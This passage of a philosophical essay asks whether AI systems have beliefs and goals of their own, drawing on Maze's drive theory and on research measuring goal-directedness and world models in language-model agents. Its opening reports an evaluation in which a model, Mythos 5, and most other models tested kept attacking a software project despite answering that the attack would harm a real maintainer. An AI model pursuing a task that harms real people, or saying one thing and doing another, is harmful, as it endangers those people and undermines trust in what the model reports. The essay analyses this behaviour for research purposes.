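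Results from the other models the researchers tested make it look less likely that one stable belief lies behind both the answers and the attacks. Six of the seven models, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their attacks. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement allows a belief-like state to vary a little with the wording of a question, but the variation here is large.

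The rate of attack alone can't establish whether the model believed the maintainer was real, because a model could attack at the same rate whether or not it believed this. The result shows only that telling the model he was real didn't change what it did.

Relational externalism doesn't help to explain the behaviour either. In July the model was related to a real maintainer, whereas in the replay there was only text from a simulator. If the model concluded that its target was simulated, it was wrong in July and right in the replay, but it continued the attack both times. A better test would be to find a state inside the model that corresponds to the target being real, strengthen it during the attack and see whether the model stops.

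## Whether AI systems have goals of their own

Mythos 5 kept attacking a software project no matter how many signs it had that the maintainer was a real person. To explain this, we would need to know what the model was trying to do as well as what it believed about him. AISI had given it a hacking task, so in one sense it had a goal. That leaves open whether an AI system can have a goal in the way that Lilian has thirst.

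Maze set two conditions for explaining behaviour by a goal. We must be able to describe the goal as a state of the system without mentioning what it aims at, and there must be a mechanism that starts and stops the behaviour. His drives were supposed to meet both conditions, because a drive "seeks nothing", as Mackay and Petocz put it, and feedback switches it off.

### What could play the part of a drive

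A thermostat meets both demands. We can describe its metal strip without mentioning a warm room, and the strip's bending turns the heating on and off. But a drive in Maze's theory also learns which objects and actions end its excitation, and a thermostat doesn't learn. If somebody leaves a window open, it will keep the heating on while the heat escapes.

A reinforcement learner is a program that acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward comes after the action, like the food that Dretske's rat gets for pressing the bar, and changes what the program does next time. It doesn't work like a drive, so the program need not want it. Nor does reward usually stop the behaviour, since a program that gets a reward for each point in a game will play until the game ends. After training, engineers can remove the reward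 and the program will act as before. Reward is therefore a good example of what Dretske called a structuring cause, but it doesn't prompt the finished program's actions.

Engineers could build something closer to a drive. Suppose a low battery makes a cleaning robot look for its charger, a full battery ends the search, and the robot gradually learns where people tend to leave the charger. By Maze's standards, this robot has a fairly complete drive, and he would have had trouble explaining why it doesn't know anything.

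A language model that uses tools is harder to fit into Maze's theory. Someone types an instruction, such as to find out why a program crashes and fix it. Other software then runs the model repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes and adds the results to its text, until the model writes that it has finished or reaches a limit. The instruction starts the behaviour, but no fixed signal like the strip's bending back ends it. The model stops when its calculations make "done" a likely output, and for now we can hardly describe what those calculations respond to without saying that the model judges the program to be fixed. That description mentions the aim, so it doesn't meet his first demand. Researchers who study the model's activations may eventually find a description that does.

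Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within objectives that people programmed in advance. Maze could not have used this argument, because on his theory evolution fixed our drives before we were born, and nobody chooses to be thirsty. If Lilian's thirst is still her own, a goal can belong to a system that didn't choose it. The better reason to doubt that language models have goals of their own is that nothing in them obviously does what thirst does in her.

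### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Testing for agents this way doesn't involve looking for a drive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

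Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off to the left or the right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and slips the other way with probability 1 − p. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q and otherwise in the left-hand one. At first p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

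0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens when we change the ice or the cheese.

| p (goes where it meant to) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it sets off right | Chance if it sets off left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
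| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The test goes like this.

1. Let the mouse have enough trials to learn how the ice and the cheese behave, and record which way it goes.
2. Change p or q, let it learn again, and see whether it changes direction.
3. Hand out the cheese without regard to where the mouse ends up. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
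4. Arrange things so that its choice has no effects at all. If it still adjusts its choice to changes in the cheese, it wasn't adjusting for the sake of the consequences.

In the first row of the table, a clockwork mouse that always goes right would move exactly as a hungry mouse does. We can tell them apart only by changing what going right leads to, so we have to test the mouse and its surroundings together.

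This test need not support externalism, because the hungry mouse changes direction only if it learns that something has changed. If someone alters the ice overnight, its first move in the morning will be the same as before. Kenton and colleagues accept this, since they require that the mouse be aware of the change. The test is therefore compatible with the claim that inner duplicates who receive the same stimulation move alike. It involves changing the mouse's surroundings, but the mouse's goal may still depend on what is inside it, just as a powder's solubility may depend on its own structure even though we test it by putting the powder in water.

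Whether something counts as an agent also depends on how much we include in the system. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer adapts.

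A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but its behaviour can still change with what it reads. If it reads in a manual that the command it was about to use now erases files, it will often choose another. By this definition, it is an agent in at least some tasks. The replay of Mythos 5's attack was a similar experiment. An instruction not to attack changed the model's behaviour, but signs that the maintainer was real did not. Unless the model disbelieved those signs, this is some evidence that avoiding harm to the maintainer was not one of its goals during the attack.

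Maze would have objected, correctly, that this test still identifies a goal by what it aims at. Kenton and colleagues add that the answer depends on which variables an investigator includes. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. But passing the test shows that something in the mouse links what it learns about the ice to which way it goes, so a physiologist would know what to look for.

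### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Agents can pursue a goal more or less consistently. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured this by how much better we can predict a system's actions if we suppose that it is pursuing a given quantity. They based the measure on Dennett's intentional stance. In simplified form,

score = average of [log P(action | pursuing the goal) − log P(action | choosing at random)].

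The first probability comes from a model of a system that pursues the goal with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. We choose the degree of success that best fits the behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it on 80 per cent of trials. The best-fitting model also gives it an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, under that model and log 0.5, or −0.69, under random choice. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options.

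A clockwork mouse that always went right would score 0 on this measure, which is the correct result. But if the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69, because the measure depends on what a system does and not on what it would do if things changed. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give it a negative score instead. They also prove that a system always scores 0 for a quantity it can't affect.

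A low score may mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. A mouse that finds the cheese only 80 per cent of the time could be half-hearted or short-sighted. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

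One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. To find out what the model was capable of, the researchers separately had it estimate one block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if its estimates were always that good. As a made-up example, suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, a model using its full abilities would build one of 17, and it actually builds one of 16.5. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

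They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with each number of blocks from three to five. Most models were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them.

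The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so it doesn't show that the models lacked motivation. As Everitt and colleagues say, developers may also have trained them to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and someone with two aims often won't fully pursue either.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They had the model move through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, towards a goal square that it could always see. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid,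 two equally short routes led to the goal, with a key on one of them, and the model took the key in about 67 per cent of trials. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, and that its instructions didn't always override this.

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructions got around 70 per cent of the squares right and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Internalists would explain Lilian's reaching for gin in a similar way. But when the researchers altered activations at a single layer,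 at positions like those the probes had read, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered activations across all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The reconstruction may therefore show what information the model contained without showing which states guided its moves.

What a model writes about its goal is weaker evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans written by models playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Across all the models, they gained about 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and about 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini also mentioned the objective more often the more territory it held, so doing well may have led to the mentions rather than the other way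 round.

### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its surroundings. By this they mean that someone who knew only how the agent would act for each goal could work out how its surroundings behave. Their method is to give the agent either-or goals.

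Suppose a lever works three times in four. The agent succeeds if it presses a green button and the lever then works at most k times in ten pulls, or if it presses a red button and the lever then works more than k times. It can't control the lever, so it does best by choosing the likelier option. When k is 7, red succeeds with probability 0.53 and green with 0.47. When k is 8, green succeeds with probability 0.76. A perfect agent therefore switches from red to green between 7 and 8, and an observer can infer from this that the lever works about three-quarters of the time.

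Real agents are imperfect, so the theorem allows for some failure. Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and n the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. Suppose that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

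For the lever, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 if n is 11 and at most about 0.065 if n is 101. So an agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model.

The proof assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the rules don't change, that the agent can see the current state completely, and that it doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed the last two assumptions, though an observer can extract only a less accurate model from an agent that randomises. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its next action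 need not contain a model, so the theorem doesn't imply that a thermostat contains a model of the house.

This gives internalists some support. Even an agent that sees everything around it can't see what the lever will do on the next ten pulls, so whatever guides its choice must already be in the agent. The same is true of the man who gets up for the seven o'clock train. This is a difficulty for the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that the world is its own best model, so that a machine could behave intelligently by responding to its surroundings without representing them.

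However, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a representation. The observer works out the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history, although no entry in it would stand for the lever. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Maze and Michell could accept this result, because they agreed that a knower's brain has to be in a suitable state. The theorem doesn't help with wide content either, since an observer would extract the same numbers from identical agents on Earth and Twin Earth.

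The theorem also assumes that we already know the agent's goal, so we can't use it to find out whether the agent has one of its own. Richens and colleagues point out that other methods use behaviour and a model of the surroundings to work out the goal. In either case, we need to know two of the three (goal, behaviour and model) to find the third.

### Goals or useful descriptions

We often know only a language model's behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with a dog. We can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from what it does, because we know that it wants the food. It is much less clear what drives a language model has, if any, so we may have to guess its beliefs and goals together. According to Arghal and colleagues, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that there are strict limits on inferring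 an agent's goals from its behaviour when the agent's inner model may differ from its real surroundings.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by probing inner states. One of their worries is that goals are often coarse or only partly specified. For instance, a model that restores a missing file might be trying to restore the file, to follow its instructions or to satisfy the user, and it would run the same commands with any of these goals.

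We can separate some of these descriptions by experiment. If the user says that she no longer wants the file and the model stops, restoring the file wasn't its final goal. Some ambiguity will remain, as it does with people. Lilian might want water, a drink or an end to her thirst. If we offer her juice and she takes it, we have ruled out water. We can't always choose between the remaining descriptions, but that doesn't show that she has no goal. Maze's account also gives us a reason to prefer the description that identifies what switches the behaviour off.

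At the other extreme, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts it as good evidence that a system really is an agent if describing it as one is useful. This is reasonable when the description still works in new circumstances, but usefulness is poor evidence when circumstances never vary, as with the clockwork mouse whose cheese is always on the right.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of theories, language agents can have both beliefs and desires. These agents store their plans and information as ordinary sentences, which a language model reads and acts on. The paper remarks that on Fodor's theory, their language of thought is English. A stored sentence about hosting a party also meets Maze's first demand better than most desires do, because we can describe its letters without mentioning parties. It works as a desire, and not just a note, because of how the rest of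 the system responds to it, and that response again depends on the language model.

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement are agents and that those trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns to match correct answers, are not. Both kinds meet Dretske's criteria, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But only reinforcement is sensitive to how an output affects later inputs, so only it produces systems that exploit such effects. By this standard, training a model to predict the next word doesn't make it an agent, because its prediction doesn't affect the text it sees next. Further training by reinforcement on tasks with many steps may make it one.

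This is a better distinction than usefulness, because it rests on a fact about the system's history that doesn't depend on an observer. But, like Dretske's theory, it has trouble with cases like Swampman, since an accidental copy of the trained model would not count as an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) avoids this by defining agents by their present ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways. The theorem about world models doesn't establish that a system has this ability, since the information could be in its policy without the system ever using it to compare possible actions.

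There may be no single answer to whether AI systems have goals of their own. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) offers an account that lets us compare artificial systems in detail, which the examples here seem to require. A thermostat has a mechanism that starts and stops its behaviour but can't adapt to a new heater, whereas a language model can adapt to a new command but has no obvious mechanism of that kind. Some tests already grade systems by how stable their goals are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale on which a system at level 0 merely reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context. But stability doesn't make a goal the system's own, because a system could hold firmly to a goal that someone has just given it.

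The useless key is more promising, because nobody told the model to collect it. Moving towards it could just be a habit, like reaching for a light switch during a power cut. To find out, researchers could block the short route to the key or require extra moves to pick it up. If the model took a detour to reach the key and stopped seeking it after picking it up, it would be pursuing something that its instructions didn't mention. Researchers would then have to find the state that started the pursuit and the signal that ended it.
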